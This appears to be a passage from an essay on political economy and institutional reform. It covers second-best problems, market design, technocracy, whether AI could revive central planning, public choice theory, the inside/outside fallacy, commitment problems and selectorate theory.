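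A reformer who cares about pollution might leave the monopoly in place and tax it 40 per unit instead. The company then earns *Q* × (60 − *Q*) and cuts its output to 30, which is a loss of 450. The table gives all four combinations.

| | No pollution tax | Pollution tax of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **Monopoly** | makes 50, loss of 50 | makes 30, loss of 450 |
| **Competition** | makes 100, loss of 800 | makes 60, no loss |

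Both reforms together produce the best result, but either one alone makes things worse, because the monopoly, though itself a fault, happened to limit the pollution.

The reformer can't decide what to do here from the principle that competition is good or the principle that polluters should pay, because the answer depends on how much damage each unit does. If each unit did only 10 of damage, the monopoly would cause a loss of 800 and competition would cause a loss of 50. Breaking up the company and changing nothing else is an improvement if the damage is below 25 per unit and a mistake if it is above 25, so someone has to measure the damage.

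This theory is as much a problem for cautious reformers as for grand designers, though opponents of grand designs sometimes use it to argue for caution. Someone who changed one institution at a time could try each reform in the table, find that it did harm, and return to the monopoly permanently. To find the better arrangement, they would have to consider both changes together.

### A distant peak

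The American philosopher Gerald Gaus built a general argument from this kind of interaction in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He imagined every possible society as a point on a landscape, with similar societies close together and more just societies on higher ground. If each institution did the same amount of good whatever the others were like, the landscape would have a single peak, and reformers could reach it by making one improvement after another. Because institutions interact, Gaus thought the landscape was rugged, with many peaks. In the example above, the untaxed monopoly is a small peak. Either step away from it leads down, and the highest point lies beyond the dip.

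The economist Amartya Sen argued that people can improve a society without knowing what a perfect one would look like, just as they can compare the heights of two mountains without having heard of Everest. Gaus replied that a series of improvements may lead away from the best society, as climbing the nearest hill may lead away from the highest one. An ideal would then be useful as something to aim for. But people understand societies like their own much better than very different ones, so they are least able to judge an ideal that is far from what they know.

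If twenty institutions could each take two forms, there would be 1,048,576 possible societies, and only twenty of them would differ from the present one in a single respect. Suppose a reformer has a 90% chance of correctly predicting the effect of each change. If the ideal is ten changes away, the chance that all ten predictions are right is about 35%. Pursuing the ideal may also mean passing up a fairly safe improvement that requires fewer changes. Gaus thought that people devoted to an ideal would keep making this sacrifice for a society they knew little about, which is the tyranny his title refers to.

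However, a society can be very different from the present one and still be familiar. When New Zealanders voted in 1993 to replace their British-style elections with a proportional system, they could study decades of German experience with a similar one. But examples from abroad help most with single institutions, and nobody has lived in a society built wholly from first principles. A nearby change may also go wrong, as the monopoly example shows. Its main advantage is that people can see the result fairly soon and may be able to undo the change, which is part of Karl Popper's case for reforming one institution at a time.

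### Rules that draw out knowledge

Economists who work on market design have overcome some of this ignorance by writing rules that give people good reason to reveal what they know. Alvin Roth, who shared the 2012 Nobel prize in economics with Lloyd Shapley, worked on two of the best-known examples.

One of them is kidney exchange. Nearly every country forbids the sale of kidneys, so prices can't match donors with patients. Many patients have a relative who is willing to donate a kidney, but their body would reject it. If one patient's husband can give to a second patient, and the second patient's sister can give to the first, both patients can have a transplant. In the mid-2000s Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver helped surgeons in New England set up a system that collected medical data on such pairs of patients and relatives and searched for possible swaps.

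At first, surgeons performed all the operations in a swap at the same time, because a donor whose relative had already received a kidney might back out. This limited how many pairs could take part. Later exchanges were often chains that began with a donor who wanted nothing in return, so each patient could receive a kidney before their relative gave one. If a donor backed out, the chain stopped, but the next patient still had a willing donor. The designers ran into another problem when hospitals matched their easiest pairs themselves and submitted only the difficult ones. Roth and Itai Ashlagi proposed giving hospitals credit for submitting easy pairs.

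The other example is the assignment of children to state schools. Boston used to fill each school with the children who had ranked it first, and considered second choices only if places remained. Suppose three schools, North, South and West, have one place each. Ana and Ben both like North best and South second, while Cal likes South best and North second. None of them wants West. Ben has priority over Ana at North, and Ana has priority over Cal at South. If everyone ranks the schools honestly, Ben gets North, Cal gets South and Ana gets West. Ana would have got South if she had ranked it first. Some Boston parents met to share advice on how to fill in the form.

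In 2005 Boston adopted a method called deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley had described in 1962. Each child applies to their first choice, and the school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority. A child who is turned away applies to the next school on their list, which may then drop a child it was holding. Suppose Ana loses a place at North to Ben and applies to South, which drops Cal because Ana has higher priority. Cal then applies to North, is turned away, and goes to West. No place is final until the applications stop, so no child can gain by ranking the schools dishonestly. New York introduced a similar system for its high schools in 2003. In the first year, the number of students whom officials placed at a school they hadn't listed fell from about 30,000 to about 3,000.

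These designed institutions work, and they show that a designer doesn't always need to know what everyone wants. But several things made the problems manageable. Parents could give the designers what they needed in a short list, and doctors could measure whether a kidney was suitable. Most people agreed on the aim. School boards and hospitals already existed and could adopt the new procedure, and economists could test it on past applications first and leave the rest of society as it was. Citizens couldn't rank a million possible societies, most of which they couldn't imagine. Assignment methods also don't create more good schools.

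### Weyl and Alexander on technocracy

The economist Glen Weyl, who designs auctions and voting systems, has warned other designers against overconfidence. In *Why I Am Not a Technocrat* (2019), he criticized leaving policy to experts who use formal methods to optimize social outcomes. He argued that ordinary people have knowledge a design needs but can't express it in the form the experts accept. One of his examples was an auction in which the US government bought broadcasting rights from television stations and resold them to phone companies. Investors had bought stations beforehand, and Weyl thought the rules let them hold some back to drive up the price. He wanted designers to explain their proposals in plain language so the public could notice such problems and demand better rules.

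Alexander replied in *Contra Weyl on Technocracy* (2021) that Weyl had conflated whether a decision comes from above or below with whether it rests on a fixed mechanism or on someone's judgement. A formula that divides a state into compact voting districts is a mechanism, and Alexander preferred it to letting legislators judge which boundaries would help their party. He also defended some decisions made from above, including school desegregation and coronavirus lockdowns. Weyl answered that activists had fought for desegregation for decades, so experts deserved little of the credit. Alexander pointed out that Soviet communism had also had a popular movement behind it, yet its collective farms were clearly not based on local knowledge.

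Alexander thought Weyl's account of the auction described a good mechanism being replaced by a worse one, perhaps because companies that stood to profit had lobbied for the change. He doubted a public debate about reserve prices would have helped. He admitted he had been unfair to suggest that Weyl relied only on stock examples of failed planning, and said they seemed to mean different things by "technocracy".

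Voting districts show what each of them got right. In 2010 Florida's voters amended the state constitution to require compact districts, and in 2012 the state's supreme court used the new standards to throw out the Senate's map. The compactness rule was crude, but outsiders could check whether legislators had followed it. Yet even with a formula, someone has to decide whether prisoners count as residents of the town that holds them, and mathematics can't settle that. Weyl is right that the public should be able to see and dispute such choices. That is a reason to publish a mechanism's assumptions, but it doesn't show that legislators would judge better.

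### Would AI change the answer?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that advanced AI could weaken Hayek's case in two ways. It could turn unspoken local knowledge into data that a company's headquarters can copy, and it could let headquarters process far more information at once. In their model of a company with two cafés, if only the local managers can hold the knowledge about their customers, it is better for the managers to own the cafés, because ownership gives them more reason to keep learning. If that knowledge can be transferred, central ownership is sure to be better when λ > 1 + 3α. Here λ is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates both cafés, and α is the share of that effort's value that the manager could produce without headquarters. If α is 0.2, for example, the threshold for λ is 1.6.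 In a larger chain, the gain required from coordination doubles if headquarters can keep track of only half the cafés, so greater processing power favours central ownership.

The early evidence comes mostly from retailing. In the 1980s the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The market share of the four largest American retailers has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%.

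A chain of shops is still very different from a planned economy. In *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, Davidson (2024) argues that companies can plan only because markets outside them produce prices. A cookie company choosing between two ovens can look up their prices, but a government that had replaced every market could not. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the chapter, Goldfarb objects that AI could also move knowledge the other way. An independent café owner might gain the forecasting and purchasing skills that only a large chain has now. He also questions drawing conclusions about Hayek and command economies from a model of companies, though he says that political economy is not his main field.

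The economist Donald Boudreaux (DBx 2026) wrote that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives fuller reasons, arguing that a bank manager who senses something wrong with a borrower relies on years of experience that no dataset captures. This argument is risky because, as the essay acknowledges, people once said the same about driving.

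Its other argument is that some preferences don't exist until people can act on them, so AI couldn't learn them from existing data, however capable it was. Sony's surveys found no demand for a cassette player that couldn't record, but the company's co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. Until people had tried one, there was no settled fact about how much they wanted it, so even a planner with perfect records couldn't have looked it up. An AI planner could find out by making a few thousand and offering them for sale. But the trial would be informative only if people were free not to buy, just as Tanzania's farmers were free not to move into the government's planned villages before 1973.

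## The assumption that rulers will do what is best

A reformer who knew which policy was best would still need someone in power to adopt it. The benevolent-despot assumption is that a government will adopt and carry out whatever policy someone shows to be best. Economists have often made this assumption, working out the best tax or level of spending and leaving the government to put it into effect.

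The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell criticized this assumption in 1896. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, quotes his remark that the theory of public finance still rested on the "outdated political philosophy of absolutism". Wicksell imagined the ruler this theory had assumed, who would rank public needs by importance and spend his revenue accordingly, without worrying much about whether each subject got value for money. He was more worried about real governments, and according to Thomas (2023), in *Knut Wicksell*, the dangers he listed included an executive with private motives and the excessive influence of the rich in parliament. He wanted parliament to vote on each expense together with the tax that would pay for it, and to require nearly everyone's consent. He expected this to make government larger, because people would stop opposing useful services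 once they were sure nobody could overcharge them.

The American economist James Buchanan, whose criticism of Hayek came up earlier, based his career on Wicksell's complaint. A profile by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (2003) quotes him listing it among the reasons he had always been an outsider in his profession. He helped found public choice theory, which studies voters, politicians and officials the way economists study buyers and sellers. In a 1977 passage quoted by DBx, he wrote that governments embody the choices of "quite ordinary people", including the bureaucrats who carry out decisions and make some of their own.

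Holcombe's *Make Economics Policy-Relevant* gives a well-known example of the habit these critics were attacking. Paul Samuelson's 1954 article "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure" explained why markets may supply too little of goods that everyone shares, such as national defence, but didn't analyse how a government would decide what to spend. In 1947 Milton Friedman had made a similar criticism of a book by Abba Lerner, writing that what first looked like a concrete proposal was often just "an admonition to the state that it behave correctly and intelligently".

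Critics of public choice often say it treats officials as interested only in money. In his 1986 Nobel lecture, excerpted by Cafe Hayek (2017), Buchanan replied that the theory needs to assume only that people put some value on their own income or position, though they may value other things more.

This assumption can fail even when an official is fairly public-spirited. Suppose an inspector fines any fish farm on Alexander's lake that doesn't filter its waste, and he minds each dollar of damage to the lake as much as losing ten cents himself. One unfiltered farm does $1,000 of damage a month, so he would refuse a $90 bribe to overlook it. But the owner gains $299 a month by disconnecting the filter and can offer $200, which the inspector will accept. To refuse every bribe that would leave the owner better off, the inspector would have to mind each dollar of damage as much as losing about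 thirty cents. An owner who cared that much about the other farms would filter his waste without being inspected.

### The inside/outside fallacy

A reformer who explains pollution by the owners' selfishness and then relies on an incorruptible inspector may be committing the inside/outside fallacy. Posner and Vermeule illustrate the fallacy in *Inside or Outside the System?* with an imaginary paper on constitutional law. The paper assumes that all officials are ambitious and try to increase their power, then proposes that judges solve the problem by adopting certain rules, although judges are officials too.

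In Posner and Vermeule's account, the writer has switched between two points of view. Political scientists look at officials from outside and explain their actions by their motives. A lawyer addressing a court takes the judge's point of view and asks what the judge ought to do for the public good. Either approach makes sense alone, but it is a mistake to explain a problem with a pessimistic theory of motives and then ignore that theory when proposing a solution.

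One of their real examples is "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (2006), by the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes. James Madison, one of the framers of the US Constitution, expected Congress and the president to restrain each other because each would guard its own powers. Levinson and Pildes argued that politicians are loyal mainly to their parties rather than to their branch of government, so neither branch has much reason to restrain the other when one party controls both. They suggested that judges could provide some of the missing restraint, and that new rules could protect the minority party in Congress and shield government agencies from partisan control.

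Posner and Vermeule objected that parties choose the judges. When American judges disagree about a case, the party of the president who appointed each judge is generally the best single predictor of that judge's vote. Life tenure protects judges from pressure, but it also frees them to follow their own partisan preferences. The proposed rules have a similar problem, because many would need the approval of both houses of Congress and the president. They would be easiest to pass when one party controlled all three, but that party would have the least reason to want them. Levinson and Pildes sometimes wrote that "we" could adopt such rules, and Posner and Vermeule asked who "we" were.

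Levinson and Pildes had partly anticipated this. They wrote that party politics also affects the courts, at least in the long run, and that people should therefore limit their hopes for what courts can do.

Posner and Vermeule thought the most satisfactory way to avoid the fallacy was to offer only advice that officials would follow out of self-interest. The filibuster, for example, lets a minority of US senators block a bill. The majority party often keeps the filibuster because it expects to need it later. A reformer could tell both parties that they have misjudged their interests, perhaps because a deadlocked Senate will drive voters to a third party. That claim might be false, but it doesn't require any senator to be public-spirited. In November 2013, the Democratic majority ended the filibuster for most presidential nominations, and in 2017 a Republican majority did the same for Supreme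 Court nominations.

But this kind of advice is useful only when the public interest coincides with an official's own interest and the official hasn't noticed. Posner and Vermeule conceded that such cases might be so rare that the adviser would have almost no public-spirited advice left to give.

A reformer could instead assume that officials are selfish most of the time and public-spirited, say, 5% of the time. That assumption is consistent, but occasional virtue doesn't always help. Suppose judges and legislators respect the president's legitimate powers while the president keeps trying to take theirs. The presidency will gain power, and Madison's balance might have worked better if all three branches had been equally grasping. This is another second-best problem, like the monopoly that happened to limit pollution.

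Posner and Vermeule asked only for consistent assumptions, and said repeatedly that they were making no claim about what officials are really like. They admitted that some set of consistent assumptions can justify almost any proposal. So showing that a reformer has committed the fallacy doesn't show that the reform would fail.

### Players and referees

In *Getting Substantive*, the legal scholar Charles Barzun argues that the charge of inconsistency can't be that neutral. He considers a proposal to punish footballers more severely for diving (pretending to have been fouled). The proposal assumes that players will cheat and that referees will apply the new penalty honestly. These assumptions don't contradict each other, because players and referees have different jobs. Federal judges also have a different job from politicians, with secure salaries, life tenure and their own professional norms.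 Posner and Vermeule can find an inconsistency only if they first deny that these differences matter much, which is a claim about what judges are like.

Barzun cited research that supports the traditional view of judges. For instance, the political scientist Thomas Keck examined cases in which the US Supreme Court struck down federal laws. He found that much of the court's reasoning reflected concerns, such as how the Constitution divides the power to make law, that had little to do with the party politics of the time.

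He also turned the charge against Posner and Vermeule themselves. They had criticized judges who justify a decision with a useful fiction, partly because such deception is hard to defend in a democracy, but that criticism is itself advice to behave better. Law professors also work in institutions, where they compete for esteem, influence and pay. By their own standard, Posner and Vermeule should have shown other law professors that being consistent would advance their careers.

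Barzun is right that a reformer can escape the fallacy by saying how the people who will provide the cure differ from those who caused the problem. But his comparison with football omits how judges are chosen. The president nominates federal judges and the Senate confirms them, whereas a winning football team doesn't choose the next referee. Tenure and professional norms may outweigh the effects of that selection in some cases but not in others. Posner and Vermeule themselves wrote that law matters as well as party, and that judges seem most partisan when the stakes are high. Disputes between Congress and the president usually have high stakes, so a reformer should be especially careful about relying on judges to settle them.

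### Advising a fault line

The problem is harder if a theory claims to predict what governments do. If the theory already explains a government's choices, advising that government seems pointless. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati and two colleagues named this the determinacy paradox in 1984. *Will Free Trade with Political Science Put Normative Economists Out of Work?* (O'Flaherty and Bhagwati, 1997) compares giving such advice to advising the San Andreas fault to be quiet.

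Their main example is a theory of government borrowing by Guido Tabellini and Alberto Alesina. In a simple version, one group of voters cares only about roads and another cares only about parks. Taxes bring in 100 each year, and the group in power spends everything on its own project. A group gets a benefit of 7 if 50 is spent on its project, 10 if 100 is spent and 12 if 150 is spent. This year's majority can borrow 50, which next year's government must repay. Each group has an even chance of winning next year's election.

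If the majority balances its budget, it gets 10 this year and has an even chance of another 10 next year, so it can expect 15. If it borrows, it gets 12 this year and has an even chance of 7 next year, so it can expect 15.5. The majority gains by borrowing because the other group may have to repay the debt.

| Expected benefit over two years | Balanced budget | Borrowing 50 |
|---|---|---|
| **This year's majority** | 15 | 15.5 |
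| **This year's minority** | 5 | 3.5 |
| **Someone who doesn't yet know which group will govern first** | 10 | 9.5 |

Before the first election, both groups would want a rule against borrowing, but afterward the winners would no longer want one. O'Flaherty and Bhagwati said that this kind of theory has no policy implications. An economist can calculate what a balanced-budget rule would achieve, but the theory implies that the winners won't adopt one.

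They considered four popular ways of avoiding this conclusion and rejected them all. One was to ignore political science, as many economists used to, but governments would still have motives of their own, and economists would go on giving advice that nobody took. Economists had known since at least 1959 that higher rush-hour tolls on the Hudson River crossings could make people around New York much better off, yet they had little idea why nobody had introduced them. In 2001, four years after the article came out, the agency that runs the crossings began charging many drivers less outside the rush hour.

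Buchanan and his followers hoped instead to advise the people who write constitutions. O'Flaherty and Bhagwati replied that those people have interests too. They pointed out that New Jersey's constitution has a section on bingo games for senior citizens, which looks very much like the product of ordinary politics. They accepted that the founders of a new country may not know what positions they will hold in it, but thought such cases were too rare to rely on.

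Other economists look for freedom of choice in theories that allow more than one equilibrium, as in the village with two possible trading conventions. The government could then push people towards the better one. O'Flaherty and Bhagwati objected that only one outcome will happen, so a theory that allows two has left out whatever decides between them. If a calculator can't find square roots, its owner still isn't entitled to say that the square root of 7 is 5. Their point about theories is fair, but the missing factor may be a reformer. If Mackie was right about foot-binding, a description of Chinese marriage customs that left out the reform associations would have missed what ended the practice.

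Economists also can't avoid the paradox by saying that their theories cover only small parts of the world and leave plenty of room for choice. It arises even in the theory of borrowing, which is a small one.

### Whom to advise

O'Flaherty and Bhagwati's own answer is that people still have to make their choices even if a theory could predict them. A social scientist with an excellent theory of Columbia University's economics department might be able to predict what each member would drink at breakfast. The members would still have to decide between orange juice and milk, because they can't look up the answer. Even a member who was shown the prediction would have to decide whether to believe it. Similarly, an adviser can't know what she will recommend until she has thought about it, so she should treat her own choices as open, even if a future historian could explain them all.

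This answers the suggestion that all advice is pointless, since a minister who is listening has to make up his mind too. But it doesn't show that he will have any reason to do what the adviser wants. O'Flaherty and Bhagwati thought advice made sense when the adviser knew something the listener didn't and their interests overlapped. Someone who wants to visit a friend, for example, will follow the friend's directions. American economists had no such influence over Saddam Hussein at the time, and he was unlikely to change Iraq's farm prices just because they thought he should.

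For this reason, O'Flaherty and Bhagwati thought economists would often do better to advise citizens. The public usually has more to learn from an economist than officials do. Economists also tend to judge a policy by its effects on many people, as citizens might, while officials have their own interests to consider. Marx wrote for workers rather than the governments of his day, and Keynes hoped to influence later generations. They also cited the political scientist John Zaller's work on the Vietnam War. He found that American elites' turn against the war changed how journalists reported it, and that public opinion then changed too.

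Economists have interests too. A bank may pay an economist to write about banking, and citizens cannot easily tell whose advice is disinterested. Many policies also help some people and harm others, so there may be no single public to advise.

Timing also matters in the roads and parks example. This year's majority will reject an immediate ban on borrowing. But suppose the ban would start after the next election, and the table also describes the two years after that. Neither group knows who will be in power then, so both prefer the 10 they would get with the ban to the 9.5 they could expect without it. An economist might therefore fail to win support for an immediate ban with an argument that would persuade the same people to accept a later one.

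In *Economists as Advisers to Politicians and to Society*, Dixit (1997) thought the paradox was false. A game reaches an equilibrium only when the players choose the moves that produce it, so a predictable result doesn't mean they had no choice. He also rejected the comparison with breakfast, because one person's orange juice has almost no effect on the market, while a single politician may be powerful enough to change what happens. He expected economists to keep finding politicians to advise, provided they analysed a proposal's politics as carefully as its economics.

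Dixit's reply works better against the paradox than against the problem of motives. In the borrowing example, the majority freely chooses to borrow because it gains. An adviser who understood the politics could suggest the delayed ban, but would waste time explaining the harm that deficits do.

Sharing the politician's aims may not be enough either. Basu (1997), in *On Misunderstanding Government*, devised a game in which an adviser and a politician want very similar things, yet the adviser has no straightforward way to pass on what she knows. Suppose, in a simpler case, that an adviser always wants a minister to spend slightly more on flood defences than he would choose if he had all the facts. She has a reason to exaggerate the risk, so he discounts what she tells him. If she expects this, she exaggerates more. Eventually he may learn very little from her figures, even though they would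 have agreed on almost everything.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

If rulers would lose from a good reform, the people who gain from it could try paying them to accept it. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who can bargain freely and enforce their agreements will reach an efficient arrangement, whoever starts with the legal rights. Applied to politics, this idea would imply that wasteful policies never last, because the winners from any reform that does more good than harm can compensate the losers, including the rulers, and still be better off.

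Acemoglu argues in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* that such bargains fail because those in power can't bind their own future actions. No outside agency can force a government to keep its word the way a court can enforce a contract between two private companies.

Suppose a king has a monopoly on salt that earns him 30 a year and costs his subjects 100. They offer him 50 a year to end it, which would leave him 20 better off and them 50 better off. But if he keeps his power, he can take the money and bring the monopoly back. His subjects could protect themselves by requiring him to hand control of trade to an assembly, but he knows the assembly could then stop paying him. Paying him a large sum in advance wouldn't help, because he might keep both the money and his power. So the monopoly may last even though everyone can see a deal that would make them all better off.

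Rulers have the same difficulty when they promise to compensate other people. A government that wants to close a coal mine might offer the miners a pension for life. The miners can strike while the mine is open, but once it closes they have much less power to stop a later government from cutting the pension. So they may oppose the closure even if the pension is generous.

India's princes made such a bargain. After independence in 1947, the rulers of more than 500 princely states joined India and gave up their power. In return, many received annual payments guaranteed by the constitution. In 1970 Indira Gandhi's government tried to end the princes' privileges by presidential order, but the Supreme Court ruled against it. The next year she won an election by a large margin, and parliament amended the constitution to stop the payments. The guarantee had protected the payments for about twenty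 years, but it couldn't protect them from a majority determined to amend the constitution. The princes also had few alternatives in 1947, and more powerful rulers might have refused the same deal.

In *The Political Coase Theorem*, the economists Sebastian Galiani, Gustavo Torrens and Maria Lucia Yanguas tested the general idea in a laboratory experiment. Groups did better when players had more ways to commit themselves, even if only some players could do so or if committing meant shifting power from one player to another. Players in a laboratory can rely on the experimenter to enforce the rules, but the king and his subjects have no one to do this for them.

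The salt monopoly is the kind of conflict over who gets what that Knight describes, rather than the kind of outcome Alexander describes, which nobody wants. The king therefore has good reason to keep it unless someone can make him an offer he believes.

### Ideals for people who won't meet them

Philosophers have had a similar argument about perfectly just societies. John Rawls worked out his principles of justice by imagining a society in which nearly everyone follows just rules and helps to maintain just institutions, an approach philosophers call ideal theory. In *Unequivocal Justice* (2017), the American philosopher Christopher Freiman argued that Rawls and others assume people are selfish when explaining why we need a state, but virtuous when describing the state itself.

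Rawls thought that a just society must prevent large concentrations of wealth, partly because the rich would use their money to control politics. But if everyone in the society is just, the rich won't try to do that, and people might help the poor without a state to make them. If some of the rich are unjust, some officials may be too, and they might misuse their power to tax and regulate or run the state badly in other ways. Freiman thought a fair comparison should make the same assumptions about private citizens and officials.

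This is the inside/outside fallacy again, but defenders of ideal theory can partly answer it. Even people who want to act justly may need a government to coordinate them. A thousand fish farmers who are willing to filter their waste, provided the others do too, still need some way to know who is filtering and what to do about a broken filter. Honest people can also disagree about how much each person owes. These reasons for a state don't depend on anyone being selfish, but they don't justify every power Rawls wanted it to have. In particular, they don't explain why a society of just people would need protection from its rich members.

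In *Utopophobia* (2020), the American philosopher David Estlund argued that a standard of justice can be correct even if people will never live up to it. If a man says he can't bring himself to stop cheating his neighbours, we don't conclude that cheating them is acceptable. He is able to stop, and his unwillingness is a fault. Similarly, if a society could be just but its members are too selfish to make it so, that is a fault in them, not in the standard.

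Estlund didn't think people should always act as though others would do the right thing. He imagined two doctors, Slice and Patch, whose patient needs Slice to make a cut and Patch to close the wound. If Patch is going to play golf instead, Slice shouldn't start, because the patient would be worse off with an open wound. Both doctors ought to be there, but Slice can't work out from that alone what to do if Patch is missing.

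So Freiman and Estlund can both be largely right. Estlund's argument defends first principles as a standard for judging a society, while Freiman's applies when someone proposes a particular kind of state and has to say how its officials will behave. Posner and Vermeule accepted that a theory can consistently assume ideal people throughout. A political philosopher who describes a society of perfectly just people therefore commits no fallacy, but hasn't yet given real governments a reason to do anything.

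### What officials want and what they believe

Some researchers have measured the honesty of people who want to work for the government. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), the economists Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang asked students in the Indian city of Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and report the results. The researchers paid more for higher numbers, so improbably high totals suggested cheating. Students who seemed to cheat were more likely to want government jobs. Sebastian Barfort and colleagues used a similar test in Denmark for *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019), but found that the more honest students preferred public service.

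A small lie about dice is very different from corruption in office, and students' plans may change. But the results suggest that reformers shouldn't assume officials have the same motives everywhere. A proposal that relies on an honest inspector might be reasonable in Denmark and naive elsewhere. Its logic would be the same in both places, so judging it would require evidence about local officials.

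Even officials who care only about themselves have to work out what would benefit them. Rodrik (2014), in *When Ideas Trump Interests*, argues that economists who explain bad policies by powerful interests have overlooked this. In an earlier version of the article, he points out that their theories rest on assumptions about what people want, how they believe the world works, and what options they have. He notes that all three depend on ideas. A politician may want money or a place in history, for example, and may believe that free trade will ruin the country or enrich it.

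The options matter most to a designer, because someone can invent a new one. Suppose the king with the salt monopoly has never considered letting merchants sell salt freely and taxing them. If the tax would bring in 40 a year, he would gain 10 by ending the monopoly, and he wouldn't have to trust anyone's promise to pay him. The merchants would still have to worry that he will raise the tax later, so the idea solves only part of the problem. But it could change his policy without changing who holds power. Rodrik, who compared such policy ideas to new technology, wanted economists to take that possibility seriously.

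China's early market reforms worked in a similar way. *Reform without Losers* (2000), by Lawrence Lau, Yingyi Qian and Gérard Roland, describes how the government kept its existing plan and let a market grow beside it. Farmers still had to deliver a fixed quota of grain at the official price, but they could sell anything beyond that at market prices. City workers still received cheap grain, and the officials who supplied them kept their role. A sudden move to market prices would have required the government to compensate these groups, and they might not have believed that it would. Under the two-price system, they kept what they had. The system also gave officials a new way to make money, since anyone who could get goods at the low official price could resell them at the higher market price.

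It is hard to measure how much ideas matter, because someone has nearly always recommended a policy change before it happens. An observer can therefore credit the idea even if a change in interests would have produced the same result. Powerful groups also pay people to develop and spread ideas that suit them. Mukand and Rodrik (2018), in *The Political Economy of Ideas*, accept that ideas and vested interests influence each other, which makes their separate effects harder to distinguish. And a ruler who is open to new ideas may use them to improve a salt tax or to silence people who complain about it.

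## A ruler outside all competition

The king with the salt monopoly blocks a good reform because he would lose from it. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander considered a ruler who would lose nothing. He noted that the United States tries to keep its government out of traps with several levels of authority, checks and balances and a constitution that is hard to change, while Saudi Arabia puts one man in charge. He thought people criticized the second approach unfairly. He called a monarch an "unincentivized incentivizer", someone who can change everyone else's incentives but has already won every competition, so nothing pushes him towards a bad decision.

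Alexander didn't recommend monarchy. A country that escapes bad incentives this way has to follow "the whim of one guy" instead, and his example was the Roman emperor Caligula. He saw a trade-off between discoordination and tyranny. A ruler with a god's-eye view can coordinate everything but may turn out to be Stalin, while people with no central authority fall into every multipolar trap.

A country can also suffer from an unchecked ruler and from harmful competition beneath him at the same time. Under Stalin, Soviet factory managers hoarded materials and exaggerated their output because they were competing to meet their targets.

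### What a king needs from his supporters

Stalin also had to worry about rivals, as nearly all rulers do. A king can't collect taxes or arrest rebels by himself, so he needs obedient soldiers and officials. Selectorate theory starts from this dependence. In *Political Competition and Economic Growth*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001) describe two groups. The winning coalition is the people whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. The selectorate is the larger group from which the ruler can draw them. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, every adult could vote, but Saddam depended on the Republican Guard and his own clan.

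Suppose a ruler of 100,000 people has $1 million a year to spend. He can divide it among the members of his coalition or spend it on clean water, which is worth $500 to each resident.

| Size of coalition | Each member's share of the money | Value of clean water to each member |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100,000 | $500 |
| 2,000 | $500 | $500 |
| 10,000 | $100 | $500 |

Clean water is worth $50 million to the country in every row. A coalition of 10,000 would choose the water over the money, but a coalition of ten would much rather have the money.

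The ruler with ten supporters doesn't even have to give them $100,000 each. A rival could promise them that much, but after taking power he could choose any ten people in the country. If he chose at random, each of the old supporters would have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being picked, so the promise is worth about $10 to each of them. A promise of clean water would be worth $500 to each, since they would get the water whether or not the rival kept them as supporters. The ruler can therefore pay each supporter $1,000 and keep $990,000 for himself. If he needed 10,000 supporters, a rival could win them over by promising clean water, so the ruler would have to provide it first and would have nothing left.

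The ruler could be equally selfish in both cases. Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, two of the theory's creators, turned the theory into cynical advice in *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011). As *Selectorate theory* summarizes their rules, rulers should rely on as few people as possible, keep plenty of replacements available, and control the flow of money. They should pay their supporters just enough to keep them loyal, and never take money from them to help the public.

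Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues illustrate the theory with Leopold II, who was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909 and personally owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. In Belgium he needed the cooperation of an elected government, and he supported public works and laws to protect working women and children. In the Congo he needed only a small armed force. His agents used forced labour to collect ivory and rubber, and beat, maimed or killed people who missed their quotas.

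The comparison is striking because the same man ruled both places, but it isn't a clean test. Belgian ministers and legislators deserve much of the credit for Belgian laws. Leopold, like many Europeans of his time, may also have cared less about Africans than about Belgians, regardless of institutions. Still, he behaved worst where he came closest to Alexander's description of a monarch, and he gave up the Congo only after people outside it exposed what he was doing.

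A less dramatic test compares districts within Tanzania. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found in *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance* that districts with smaller winning coalitions got more maize vouchers and road construction, while those with larger ones got better access to health care and more electricity in homes. They counted roads as private goods, which is debatable because anyone can use a road, even if a friend of the government got the contract to build it.

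If the theory is right, Alexander's monarch has never existed, because real monarchs must keep some supporters happy. The theory also gives little reason to hope for one, since a ruler who needed no supporters could keep the whole $1 million instead of providing clean water.

### Autocrats and economic growth

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compared the 176 most democratic leaders since 1952 with 179 of the most autocratic. Income per person grew by an average of 3.04% a year under the democrats and 1.78% under the autocrats. At those rates, an income of $500 would grow in fifty years to about $2,235 in the democracy and $1,208 in the autocracy.

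They also asked whether good policy helps leaders keep their jobs. They counted leaders as exceptionally good if their countries stayed out of military conflict and had growth in the top quarter, and as exceptionally bad if the gap between the official and black-market exchange rates was in the top quarter. Such a gap lets favoured people make easy profits. The table gives how many years one leader in ten could expect to survive in office.

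| | Exceptionally good policy | Exceptionally bad policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Large coalition** | 12.5 | 8 |
| **Small coalition** | 13.5 | 19 |

Bad policy seems to help small-coalition leaders stay in power in the long run, but not at first. Half of those with good policies lasted five years, while half of those with bad policies lasted four. The figures are also consistent with already secure leaders feeling free to adopt worse policies.

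Averages for all autocracies mix one-man rule with governments in which a party or an army restrains the leader. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) separates the two. Between 1961 and 2010, growth averaged 2.4% a year in democracies and 2.31% in autocracies with strong institutions, but only 1.37% where power was concentrated in one person or a small elite. One extra percentage point of growth a year makes a country 64% richer after fifty years.

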